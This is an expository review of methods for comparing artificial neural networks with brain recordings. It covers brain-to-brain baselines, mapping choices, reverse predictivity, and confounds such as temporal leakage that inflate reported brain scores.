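A noise ceiling is a poor standard for judging a model because it usually reflects how well an individual's responses predict that same individual's responses on another occasion. Feather and colleagues point out that similarity between individuals is typically lower, and that papers often report it only in the supplement. Suppose the ceiling is 0.80, another animal's brain scores 0.60 and a model scores 0.55. The model seems to have a lot of room for improvement at 69% of the ceiling, but it reaches 92% of the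 brain-to-brain baseline.

Feather and colleagues propose a "NeuroAI Turing Test", which a model passes if it differs from brains no more than they differ from one another. Let $X_i$ be the recordings from individual $i$, let $X_m$ be the model's activity for the same stimuli, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be the chosen measure of distance. There are two sets of distances:

$$\Delta_{\text{organism}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\} \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_m, X_i)\}$$

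The model passes at significance level $\alpha$ if it meets both of these conditions:

1. A statistical test does not detect a difference between the two sets ($p \geq \alpha$).
2. The model's distances are not systematically larger than those between individuals, for instance in their mean or median.

The complete test also requires the model's behaviour to fall within the human or animal range. No current model passes this test for a whole brain, but researchers can apply its internal part to a single brain region.

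Here is an example with invented distances for four monkeys and two models:

| Comparison | Distances | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Between monkeys (six pairs) | 0.30, 0.34, 0.35, 0.38, 0.41, 0.44 | 0.370 |
| Model A to each monkey | 0.33, 0.36, 0.39, 0.42 | 0.375 |
| Model B to each monkey | 0.46, 0.49, 0.52, 0.55 | 0.505 |

A rank-sum test checks whether the numbers in one set tend to be larger than those in the other. For model A, $p = 0.91$ and the means are nearly equal, so it passes. Model B's distances are all larger than every distance between monkeys, so $p = 0.01$ and it fails at the usual 5% level.

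The first condition gets easier to meet as the data get worse. With two monkeys, as in Brain-Score's original neural benchmarks, there is only one distance between animals and two from the model, so a rank-sum test can't give a p-value below one third, however bad the model is. Only the second condition can then reject a model, and the definition does not say how large a difference in means is too large. Standard p-values are also unreliable because the distances are not independent, since each of the four monkeys above appears in three of the six pairs. Feather and colleagues reply to the general worry about small samples that science can only rule models out. That is fair, but an evaluator who wants positive evidence of a match would have to state an acceptable difference beforehand and show that the model's is smaller.

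Noise can also make the test too easy. When one brain predicts another, both sets of recordings are noisy, whereas a model's activations usually are not. Feather and colleagues therefore divide each comparison by the square root of the product of the two sides' reliabilities. For RSA between individuals A and B, each recorded in two halves, the corrected value is

$$\frac{\mathrm{RSA}(A_1, B_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{RSA}(A_1, A_2)\;\mathrm{RSA}(B_1, B_2)}}$$

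Suppose brains A and B each have a reliability of 0.5, and A and the model both have a raw similarity of 0.30 to B. After correcting for reliability, A's similarity to B is 0.60 and the model's is 0.42. The model's correction is smaller because its reliability is 1.

### Which benchmarks models already pass

In February 2025, Feather and colleagues collected published results that include a brain-to-brain baseline:

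| Recordings | Best models compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Macaque inferior temporal cortex, images of objects | About 90% |
| Human visual cortex (fMRI), natural images | About 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex | Nearly 90% |
| Rodent medial entorhinal cortex, an area used in navigation | Close to it |
| Human auditory cortex (fMRI), measured with RSA | Clear gap |
| Primate dorsomedial frontal cortex | Far below |

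They conclude that models are near the limit of what the classic tests of object recognition can measure, and that the field needs harder tests. Whether a figure of 90% counts as a pass depends on how much the individuals vary.

Feather and colleagues list language among the areas where models still fall short, but *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, reports that the strongest language models explain close to 100% of the explainable variance in fMRI and in recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. Part of the disagreement may come from how the ceiling is estimated, because estimates based on different people tend to be too low, which inflates the scores. Incidental features of the test passages, such as sentence length, can also raise language scores.

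*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt at the test so far. It compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people who watched three-second video clips, and scored 19 visual regions separately. With linear encoding models, at least one vision model matched or exceeded the brain-to-brain baseline in 13 regions. With RSA, no model reached the baseline in any region, and the best result was 86% of it.

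Even the 13 passes are weaker evidence than they seem. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the best model explained 17% of the variance in people's responses. That was 110% of what another person's V1 explained, so both left most of the variance unexplained. The model also had an advantage, because the researchers could pick whichever of its layers best matched V1, while the other person's V1 was the only candidate. Höfling and colleagues tried a second baseline, which predicts each person's responses from the average of the other nine people. Averaging removes much of the noise, so this baseline is substantially higher, and they suggest that it may be a more meaningful target. Feather and colleagues suggest that models may also sometimes beat a single brain because a model trained on varied data can resemble the average brain more than any individual does.

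Höfling and colleagues then used one person's V1 to predict every visual region of another person, which gives a profile of 19 scores. Each region has a characteristic profile that is highly consistent across people. A model layer that really resembles V1 should also produce V1's profile. Every model fell short of the consistency between people, including models that had done equally well on the ordinary scores. V-JEPA 2, a family of video models with the highest ordinary scores, did poorly on most regions. Under linear prediction, its layers matched V1 and later visual areas about equally well, although the brain's features become more complex from one area to the next. Such a model is useful for predicting V1 but is not a good model of what V1 in particular does.

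### Letting the animals choose the mapping

A linear map may be too flexible to tell good models from bad ones, but a very strict map might fail to match even two healthy brains. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose using data from pairs of animals to decide which mappings to allow. Their "inter-animal transform class" is the smallest set of mappings that relates one animal's responses to another's as accurately as possible. Researchers would first find this set, then use the same mappings to compare a model with a brain. They would also map in both directions, because either animal's responses can be used to predict the other's.

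To compare candidate mappings, Thobani and colleagues check how accurately each one predicts the same area in another subject. They also check whether it keeps different areas apart. If $a$ is the average dissimilarity between an area and the same area in other subjects, and $b$ is its average dissimilarity to other areas, the score for separation is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.6$, the score is 0.67. If the mapping is too strict, even matching areas look dissimilar, so $a$ might rise to 0.6 and $b$ to 0.8, which lowers the score to 0.25. An overly flexible mapping also lowers the score, because it makes everything look alike.

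They started with artificial subjects, copies of one image network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. A linear map related these copies only moderately well. The reason was the activation function, the fixed nonlinear step that turns a unit's summed input into its output. Before this step the copies were almost linear transformations of one another, and after it they were not. So the team built a mapping that undoes the activation function $f$, applies a linear map $W$ and then applies $f$ again:

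$$\hat{y} = f\big(W f^{-1}(x)\big)$$

This "zippering" map predicted the other copies better than a plain linear map and separated the layers better. Soft matching, a strict method that pairs individual units, did worse at both.

The team repeated the comparison on recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice, and on fMRI from seven visual areas in people who had viewed 1,000 photographs. In the mice, an approximate version of zippering again gave the best predictions. In people, ordinary ridge regression did best, perhaps because fMRI averages over too many neurons for the activation function to matter. Soft matching predicted worst in both species. In these data, the mapping that predicted best was also good at separating brain areas, although many researchers had assumed that they must trade accurate prediction against the ability to tell mechanisms apart.

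Mapping in both directions changed how some models ranked. Topographic networks learn a visual task with an added constraint that keeps units with similar responses close together on a simulated sheet of cortex. When Thobani and colleagues predicted human fMRI from the models, networks with and without this constraint scored about the same. When they predicted the models from the fMRI, which other researchers call reverse predictivity, networks with a moderate constraint scored clearly higher.

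The method is still at an early stage. Thobani and colleagues compared a few known mappings rather than searching for the best possible one, so they have only estimated the class. They acknowledge that random starting weights may poorly represent the differences between real brains. They also note that recording only some of an animal's neurons may affect results in the brain-to-model direction. A model unit could seem to have no match in the brain because the electrodes missed the neurons that resemble it.

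### A different test for every measure

The main objection to the NeuroAI Turing Test is that it leaves the choice of metric, $\mathcal{M}$, open. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that "each metric induces a distinct NeuroAI Turing Test". Using Höfling and colleagues' results for the same models and the same ten brains, a developer could report parity with a human brain in 13 of 19 regions or in none, depending on the measure.

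Feather and colleagues answer that the measure should depend on the scientific question. A linear map can test whether a model contains the same information as a brain area, but testing whether single units respond like single neurons requires a method that matches units. They recommend the strictest mapping that suits the question, and they cite Thobani and colleagues, with whom they share an author, Aran Nayebi. They also see an advantage in using many tests, because developers will find several measures harder to game than one. They think the common measures mostly agree on which kinds of model do well, although other researchers find that rankings often change with the measure.

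This is a good answer for neuroscience, where researchers start from a question about the brain. It is less helpful for evaluating AI models, because an evaluator who wants to understand a chatbot or an image classifier may have no question about the brain, and so no reason to prefer one measure over another. At a minimum, the evaluator would have to choose the measure before seeing any scores and say which property of the model it is supposed to reveal.

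The inter-animal approach leaves researchers less to choose, since the data determine the mapping. But the data favoured zippering for electrode recordings in mice and ridge regression for fMRI in people. If the resolution of fMRI explains that difference, the required mapping will change as recording equipment improves, and models that pass today will need retesting.

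## The case that predicting a brain does not show working like one

A model that passed the NeuroAI Turing Test would match brain recordings about as closely as another brain does. Sceptics don't deny that a model could do this, but they dispute what it would show. A model that works like the brain should predict the brain's activity, but a model that works differently might predict it too.

### An inference that runs backwards

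Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, rewrote claims from published papers in formal logic. In a typical example, the premises are that networks are a suitable computational basis for the brain if they correlate with fMRI data, and that they do correlate. The conclusion that they are a suitable basis follows if both premises are true, but Guest and Martin reject the first. They think nobody really believes that correlation with data is enough to show that a model does what a brain does. The premise that researchers can defend is the converse, that a model will correlate with brain data if it does what the brain does. Using that premise and an observed correlation to conclude that the model does what the brain does is a fallacy called "affirming the consequent". Similarly, rain makes pavements wet, but a wet pavement doesn't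 prove that it rained, because somebody may have washed it.

Researchers also treat failures differently from successes. If a good correlation guaranteed that a network sees as people do, no network that sees differently would have one. Networks that see differently are easy to find. A classifier can label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change that no person would notice. According to Guest and Martin, researchers usually respond that the network needs different training or extra mechanisms, and they rarely question what the correlation showed.

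Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and keep the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a chip. Opening one would not show you how the other works. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, meaning that quite different mechanisms can do the same job.

Comparing what is inside the two clocks, as a brain score would, can mislead just as comparing their outward behaviour can. Suppose the chip stores the seconds as a six-digit binary number, and the clockwork has a wheel that turns six degrees every second. The wheel's angle is then six times the sum of the binary digits, each multiplied by its place value (32, 16, 8, 4, 2 or 1). This is a weighted sum, which is exactly what an encoding model fits, so the chip's digits would predict the wheel's angle perfectly even though the chip has no turning parts.

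Scientists rarely deduce their conclusions, however, and evidence can support a claim without proving it. Guest and Martin accept this, and they have no quarrel with authors who write only that a model "may" resemble the brain. How much support a high brain score gives depends on how often models that work differently would also get one. Let $W$ mean that a model works like the brain and $E$ that it has a high brain score. Bayes' rule gives

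$$\frac{P(W \mid E)}{P(\text{not } W \mid E)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not } W)} \times \frac{P(E \mid W)}{P(E \mid \text{not } W)}$$

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of working like the brain, and 95% of models that work like the brain score highly on predicting its activity. If only 5% of other models score highly, a high score raises the chance that the model works like the brain to 95%. If 60% of them do, the chance rises only to 61%. Both sides can accept this calculation, but they disagree about the share of other models that score highly.

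### Why capable systems might converge

Defenders reply that this share is small, because hard tasks have few solutions. Many simple rules can separate daytime photographs from night-time ones, and average brightness would work fairly well. Far fewer mechanisms can recognise a thousand kinds of object from any angle, in any light and when partly hidden. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins call this the contravariance principle: the harder the task, the fewer mechanisms can do it. They argue that when a network and a brain share a difficult goal, that goal tightly constrains both. The findings of 2014 fit this well, since the networks that resembled visual cortex had learned to classify photographs without any brain data.

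The principle applies only to what the task demands. Two networks can share everything they need for recognising objects and differ in the rest. This makes *Contravariance Theory*, a recent formal treatment, relevant to measurement, because if irrelevant features can dominate an RSA comparison, systems that share a solution may still get a low score. But the remaining differences can also affect behaviour, as they seem to with the panda. A brain and a classifier also share only part of their task. An animal's visual system has to judge distances, follow moving objects and guide the body as well, none of which a classifier learns from labelled photographs.

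A related argument is based on data instead of difficulty. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, describes the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024), which holds that networks trained on large, diverse datasets tend to converge on the same representations. The reasoning is that networks trained on a small dataset each have their own blind spots, but only one arrangement of things relative to one another fits a dense enough sample of reality. In support, Mineault cites a later finding that researchers can align the representations of a text-only network and a vision-only network without any matched pairs of text and pictures. Huh and colleagues speculate that the brain's visual representations are another case of this convergence.

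The hypothesis is influential but disputed. Mineault links to work, some of it from 2026, in which critics argue that convergence does not always happen. Convergence is also hard to measure, because the evidence comes from similarity scores. For instance, larger networks can seem to converge just because they are larger, unless researchers correct CKA for its upward bias. Even true convergence would not fully answer the sceptics, because two systems may arrange the same pictures in the same way but compute that arrangement by different steps.

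Neither argument tells us how many differently built models predict the brain well. Researchers have tried to find out with several kinds of experiment.

### Predicting the model from the brain

An encoding model can ignore whatever a network computes that the brain does not. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, looked for this ignored part by also fitting the map in the other direction. They recorded from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques and asked how well the neurons' responses predict each unit in a model. If $N$ is a matrix of neural responses, with a row for each picture and a column for each neuron, a linear version of the prediction for unit $j$ is

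$$\hat{x}_j = N v_j$$

where $v_j$ holds one fitted weight for each neuron. The unit's reverse predictivity is the share of its variation across pictures that this prediction captures.

York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the press release for the version in Nature Machine Intelligence, describes the pictures: 1,320 photographs or realistic composites of ten kinds of object, such as elephants, chairs and planes, against natural, indoor or outdoor scenes, and 300 outlines, drawings and other artistic variations of the same objects.

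In the usual direction, from model to neurons, the better models explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses, but the neurons could not predict many of those models' units. When Muzellec and Kar compared monkeys with one another, each monkey's neurons predicted the other's about equally well.

The two clocks show how a fit can be perfect in one direction and poor in the other. The chip's six binary digits predict the wheel's angle exactly. A linear fit from the angle to the digits captures about 75% of the variation in the first digit, which switches on at 32 seconds, but less than 0.1% in the last digit, which flips every second.

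Muzellec and Kar call the predictable units "common" and the unpredictable ones "unique". The common units were relevant to behaviour and generalised across species. According to York University, the parts of the models that align with the brain were better at predicting human behaviour. The distinction is therefore more than statistical. It also suggests that brain recordings are better used to identify which of a model's units have a counterpart in the brain than to give the whole model a single score.

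But predicting what people do is different from predicting what the model does. A model's answer depends on every unit that its later layers use, whether common or unique. If unique units decide how a classifier labels an unusual picture, evaluators will not learn this from its resemblance to people on other pictures. They would want to know how switching off the unique units affects the model's answers.

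Some of the asymmetry could come from neurons that the electrodes missed, the problem Thobani and colleagues noted. The monkey comparison is a partial answer, because one monkey's neurons did predict another's even though they were sampled just as sparsely. Mineault points out that reverse predictivity was higher for adversarially trained networks, which learn from pictures deliberately altered to fool them. Sampling alone would not explain that difference. One interpretation is that ordinary networks pick up many brittle features that don't generalise, and that adversarial training removes some of them.

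These results seem to contradict Chen and Bonner (2025), who found that networks and brains share a small number of universal dimensions. Mineault thinks both findings are right. Chen and Bonner's method gives most weight to the dimensions along which activity varies most. If ten shared dimensions carried 90% of a network's variance and 500 others carried the rest, the method would show close agreement even though nearly all of the network's dimensions had no counterpart in the brain.

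### Whether the scores can identify a known model

A brain score might still pick out the best of several candidate models, even if all of them have many features that brains lack. Researchers can't check this directly against a brain, because nobody knows which model is correct, but they can put a known model in the brain's place and test whether their method identifies it.

In *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023), Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung replaced brain recordings with activity from known networks, then tested whether linear encoding models and centered kernel alignment (CKA) could identify the right network. The methods' accuracy varied a lot and depended partly on factors unrelated to the network's design, such as the choice of images. The scores also provided limited information about the broader type of architecture.

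*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, describes a much larger test. It used human judgments instead of brain recordings. People had looked at three pictures and picked the odd one out, 4.5 million times in all. The test had four steps:

1. Fit a linear transformation of each of twenty vision models to the human judgments, and calibrate each model so that its choices vary as much as people's do.
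2. Take one of the models and generate artificial judgments from it.
3. Fit all twenty models to these artificial judgments.
4. Check whether the model that generated the judgments is also the one that predicts them best.

The researchers repeated steps 2 to 4 with each model as the source. More data helped at first, but the success rate levelled off below 80%, even with millions of artificial judgments. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, so the method picks up real differences between models. But even with that much data, the best-fitting model was the wrong one in more than one case in five.

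The errors came mainly from the linear transformation, which changed how each model arranged the pictures relative to one another. A flexible fit can therefore make a wrong model appear correct. The number of dimensions that the transformed model effectively used also affected the errors.

Real comparisons are harder than this test in one way, because the test always included the right answer among the candidates, and no existing model is an exact copy of the visual system. When every candidate is wrong, the highest-scoring model may be the one that a linear map can most easily fit to the brain data. But the test used choices, which carry much less information than recordings from hundreds of neurons, so the 80% limit may not apply to brain scores. Work by Han and colleagues suggests that comparisons of internal activity still have the same problem.

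The researchers conclude that a comparison has to balance predictive accuracy against the ability to identify the right model. Thobani and colleagues found less of a conflict, since the mapping that predicted best in their data was also good at distinguishing brain areas. The two results are compatible because V1 and inferior temporal cortex do different jobs, while twenty vision models may all do nearly the same job and so be much harder to tell apart.

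### Replacing a layer with brain activity

A model layer can correlate with a brain region without the two having the same role in recognising an object, because much of the region's activity has nothing to do with the task. Sexton and Love (2021), in *Directly interfacing brain and deep networks exposes non-hierarchical visual processing*, therefore proposed a stricter test. They reasoned that if a layer really corresponds to a region, the network should still give the right answer when the region's activity replaces the layer's. For example, when a monkey looks at a car, signals from its visual area V4 should make the network respond "car", even though the network has received no image.

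Brains and models have different numbers of units, so brain activity must first be translated into model activity. Sexton and Love fitted a linear map from brain activity to the activity of one model layer, using pictures shown to both. They then applied the map to brain activity for new pictures, fed the result into the layer, and ran the remaining layers to get the model's output.

With fMRI data from two human studies, the network classified new pictures at better than chance. Ordinary classifiers applied directly to the same data did not, so the trained network helped. A simple linear translation was enough to connect a brain to the later stages of a network that had never received brain data, which supports the convergence argument.

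In the substitution test, every region, even V1, worked best with the later layers. Earlier studies had instead found that early visual areas correspond to early layers and late areas to late layers, and many neuroscientists took this as evidence that brains and networks process images in the same order.

To rule out blurring by fMRI as the reason, Sexton and Love turned to electrode recordings from V4 and IT in macaques. The animals had seen pictures that didn't fit the network's categories, so there was no right answer to score. The researchers instead compared the network's output for a picture with its output for the brain activity that the picture evoked, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

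$$D(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_c p(c) \log \frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

$p(c)$ is the probability that the network gives to category $c$ when it receives the picture, and $q(c)$ is the probability when it receives brain activity. The measure is zero when the outputs are identical. Both V4 and IT again worked best with late layers. When Sexton and Love applied the standard correlation method to the same recordings, they found the usual pattern, in which early brain regions match early layers and late regions match late layers. The same data therefore support two different accounts of which layer corresponds to V4, one based on correlation and the other on whether brain activity can replace the layer's activity.

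Sexton and Love attribute the result to feedback. Most of the activity in V4 reflects simple features of the picture, but IT also sends information about the object's category back to V4. The timing of the activity supports this explanation. For overall firing, V4 influenced IT first, as expected if signals travel up from the eye, but for the information that could drive the network's decision, IT influenced V4 first. The network they used has no such feedback, so if they are right, its mechanism differs from the brain's even though the two correlate fairly well.

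Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Predicting an early layer's activity from brain signals requires detailed information about the picture, while predicting a late layer's activity requires little more than the picture's category. A few hundred electrodes, or a blurred scan, may carry enough information to predict the late layer but not the early one. If so, late layers would have an advantage whichever brain region the signals came from.

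### Who did what to whom

Most comparisons of language models with brains use ordinary stories, in which passages with different meanings also have different words. A model can therefore match the brain on vocabulary alone, even if it ignores word order and so cannot tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog."

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, wrote 108 sentences to separate vocabulary from structure. They made 18 sentences from each of six base sentences, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added details or replaced a word, and others swapped roles, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". The 108 sentences form 5,778 pairs. In 918 of these pairs, both sentences come from the same base sentence and share much of their vocabulary.

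Thirty people read each sentence up to four times in a high-resolution fMRI scanner. The researchers used RSA to compare activity in the brain's language regions with four main ways of representing a sentence. The first and simplest averages the meanings of the words and ignores their order. The second uses the internal representations of transformers, with results averaged over five models. The third turns each sentence into a graph of concepts and the relations between them. The fourth, a hybrid, labels each word with its role, such as the person acting or the thing acted on, and compares the sentences role by role.

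Across all 5,778 pairs, the transformers and the word average matched the brain equally well, with correlations only 0.001 apart. An evaluator who stopped there could not have told a system that takes account of word order from one that ignores it. The 918 pairs with shared vocabulary gave a different picture:

| Model | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's similarity ratings |
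|---|---|---|
| Word average | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid with role labels | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The negative correlations come from the swapped sentences. These share their words, so the word average represents them as nearly identical, but the brain responds to them quite differently. The transformers did better than the word average but had the same fault. Fodor and colleagues predicted the ranking of the word average, the transformers and the hybrid before collecting the data, so they probably didn't find the pattern by trying many analyses.

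Transformers may still be able to tell who bit whom. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences were, its answers correlated at 0.838 with people's ratings, higher than any model in the table. The hybrid itself relies on GPT-4 to label the roles. A reviewer of *When word order matters*, an earlier version of the paper, objected that transformers could encode syntax and still get a low RSA score, since their representations may also contain other kinds of meaning. Fodor and colleagues agree that the information is present, but claim that transformers do not combine it into a representation of the whole sentence in the way the brain does. On this evidence, a model can give answers very similar to people's without representing the sentences as a human brain does.

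In the study, people's ratings of how similar the sentences were had almost no correlation with the brain activity and matched it less well than the hybrid did. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks differed too much, because the raters compared sentences side by side while different volunteers in the scanner read them one at a time. But if human judgments of meaning don't match these brain patterns, it is unclear how much the patterns reflect meaning. The correlations are also small, the sentences are few and similar in form, and the five transformers are sentence-encoding models from several years ago. The study supports its ranking of the models better than it supports any general claim about how unlike the brain current language models are.

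The design is more useful than the numbers. In the Bayes calculation, role-swapped sentences are a better test than ordinary stories because a system that ignores word order fails on them but passes on ordinary stories. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2015 brain-imaging study that made this a reasonable place to look, because it found that neighbouring parts of the left temporal cortex separately track who performs an action and who receives it. A similar approach could work for other abilities if researchers know of a case where two mechanisms would respond differently.

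### Prediction and understanding

The same disagreement now affects how large research budgets are spent. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars to train networks on vast amounts of brain data, hoping the networks will keep improving as language models did. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building such models in 2026. The contravariance argument explains why a network that learned to recognise objects might end up resembling the brain. It helps little with these new models, which predict brain recordings because researchers fitted them to such recordings.

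On November 11, 2026, The Journal of Neuroscience published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton, of the University of Washington, and Patrick Mineault about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works. They also debated whether such an explanation requires a model of the body. What an animal sees next depends on how it moves its eyes and head, but most of the networks that researchers score on still photographs don't model a body.

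In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay in The Transmitter, Zador (2026) compares AI models of the brain with the epicycles of early astronomy, which predicted the movements of the planets for a thousand years without explaining them. He contrasts these models with Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse, which use four variables to predict the impulse's shape and also show that it is caused by sodium flowing in quickly and then potassium flowing out slowly. A large network can give the prediction without the explanation. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, is more hopeful. She accepts that nobody built these systems to explain the brain, but proposes treating them as biologists treat laboratory animals, as things to alter and learn from. AI models can be used this way even if they work differently from brains, but doing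 so requires experiments on the model as well as a score.

Mineault argues in the debate that, if the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is right, we should expect capable networks and brains to converge by default, so the interesting thing to study is where they diverge. If the hypothesis held exactly, neuroscientists could wait for better AI models to converge on the brain. His essay presents evidence that this is not happening in vision.

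He first points out that models account for only about half of the variance in IT neurons, and that scores have stayed at similar levels for ten years. He sees no sign that larger and more varied datasets will close the gap, and some of the most accurate recent models predict these neurons less well than older ones did. Feather and colleagues put the best models at about 90% of the brain-to-brain baseline for the same area. The two figures can both be right, because one monkey's neurons also leave part of the variance in another's unexplained.

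Another of the gaps he lists is in geometry. Besides the extra dimensions that Muzellec and Kar found in models, Mineault discusses how activity spreads across the dimensions of a neural code. Stringer and colleagues (2019) showed mice a broad set of images and ranked the dimensions of the responses in V1 by how much variance each one carried. The variance of dimension $n$ followed

$$\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1$$

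so the tenth dimension carried about a tenth as much variance as the first. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5 it would carry about a third as much, and with an $\alpha$ of 2 only a hundredth. Stringer and colleagues argue that a value near 1 is a critical point. If $\alpha$ is lower, the fine dimensions carry so much variance that the code is no longer smooth, and a tiny change in the picture can change the response abruptly. If $\alpha$ is higher, the code has less capacity to distinguish one picture from another. Kong and colleagues (2022) found a similar value in the V1 of macaques. Mineault's view is that artificial networks strike a different balance between capacity and robustness, and that the constraints which keep brains near this point may help explain why they perform so well.

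## What the scores pick up besides the brain

Researchers can use negative controls to measure how much of a brain score comes from something other than resemblance to a brain. For instance, they can recompute the score after pairing each sentence with the brain's response to a different sentence. Some published scores keep most of their value after this change.

### Letters and sounds

Language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex of people listening to stories. Toneva explains that words with more letters usually have more sounds when spoken, so a model that tracks letters can predict activity in a brain region that tracks sounds. When Toneva's team removed information about word length from a model, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

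Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, describe the experiments in full. Six people read and listened to the same stories in an fMRI scanner. For each simple feature of the stories, such as the number of letters, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts a model's activations from that feature. They then subtracted the prediction:

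$$r = W - L\hat{\theta}$$

$W$ contains the model's activations, $L$ is the feature, and $\hat{\theta}$ contains the fitted weights. The remainder $r$ contains no linear trace of the feature. If an encoding model fitted to $r$ scores much lower than one fitted to $W$, the feature was responsible for much of the original score.

The result depended on the brain region. Simple features of the text accounted for almost all of the text models' fit to the early auditory cortex during listening, but the models kept most of their fit in regions that process language later. Removing information about the number of letters from BERT, an early text model, reduced its fit during reading by 80–100% in early visual areas and by at most 20% in the later language regions. Models trained on speech showed nearly the opposite pattern, keeping a good part of their fit in the auditory cortex but losing all of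 it in the later language regions.

Toneva adds that the team noticed the problem only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. In a brain region they understand less well, researchers might not know which feature to remove.

### Temporal leakage

The choice of test data for an encoding model matters because brain signals, especially fMRI signals, change slowly. Neighbouring samples therefore resemble each other partly for reasons unrelated to what the person is reading. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, information about the right answer leaks between the sets.

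Suppose a person reads two passages of four sentences each, and one voxel responds like this:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Passage B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Researchers could hold back the third sentence of each passage and give the encoding model only a label saying which passage each sentence comes from. The model would then predict the average of the passage's other three sentences, which is 1.03 for passage A and 0.17 for passage B. The true values are 1.1 and 0.3, so the predictions are good even though the model used none of the text. If the researchers held back all of passage B instead, the model would have no data for that label on which to base a prediction.

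A shuffled split assigns sentences to the training and test sets at random, so most passages end up in both, whereas a contiguous split keeps each passage in one set. Martin Schrimpf, who started Brain-Score, and his colleagues used shuffled splits in an influential 2021 study, *The neural architecture of language*, which compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, explained 100% of the explainable variance in one set of recordings. Models that predicted the next word better also had higher brain scores, which the team took as evidence that the brain's language system works by prediction too. Even untrained transformers did surprisingly well, which suggested that the architecture itself was brain-like.

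Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, went back to the same recordings and found the leak. To measure it, they built a baseline that contains no language at all. Each sentence $i$ gets a list of numbers, one for every sentence $j$ in the dataset:

$$x_{ij} \propto \begin{cases} e^{-(i-j)^2/2\sigma^2} & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the same passage} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

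Neighbouring sentences in a passage therefore get similar lists, and sentences from different passages get unrelated ones. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity fades. With shuffled splits, this timing baseline predicted the fMRI responses to short passages better than GPT2-XL did. It also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one of the dataset's two experiments and 63% in the other.

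### What remains without the leak

The same group then extended the analysis to 45 models and all three sets of recordings. A preprint appeared in 2025, and Nature Communications published the final version in April 2026: Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. Their main measure is the share of a language model's explained variance that a simpler baseline also explains:

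$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{baseline}}}{R^2_{\text{model}}}$$

If the baseline explains 5% of the variance, the language model 4% and the two together 5.8%, the model adds 0.8 points to the baseline. That is 20% of what the model explains alone, so the baseline accounts for the other 80%.

| Recordings | Share of GPT2-XL's result that the timing baseline accounts for (shuffled splits) | Share that simple text features account for (contiguous splits) |
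|---|---|---|
| fMRI, 10 people reading short passages | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface, 5 people reading single sentences | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| fMRI, 5 people listening to stories | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

With contiguous splits, the timing baseline scores zero by design. GPT2-XL's scores also fell but stayed significantly above zero, so leakage explained only part of them. The simple features in the right-hand column explain much of the rest. These are position (where a sentence comes in its passage, or a word in its sentence) and word rate (how many words the person takes in per brain sample). For the short passages, Hadidi and colleagues also included static word vectors, which represent a word by the same numbers in every context.

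Leakage raised some scores more than others, which changed the rankings. In the data on short passages, GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored best with shuffled splits, while its middle layers scored best with contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from −0.60 to −0.86. The link between next-word prediction and brain score also disappeared with contiguous splits when the researchers excluded the static word vectors and compared only models that use context.

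Rankings also depended on how the researchers extracted activations. In these data, fMRI gives one response per sentence, while a language model produces a separate list of activations for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can use the last token's activations, or average or sum the activations across all tokens. In the short passages, the last token is always a full stop. In a model that reads from left to right, only that token can draw on the whole sentence, whereas in a model that reads in both directions, every token can. Left-to-right models scored significantly higher in 51% of head-to-head comparisons when Hadidi and colleagues used the last token, but in under 10% when they used the average or the sum. They used contiguous splits throughout, so the difference did not come from leakage.

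### Why untrained models score well

Position and word rate accounted for over 98% of the variance that an untrained GPT2-XL explained in each of the three datasets. Adding the untrained model to these two features did not significantly improve the prediction for any voxel, electrode or region.

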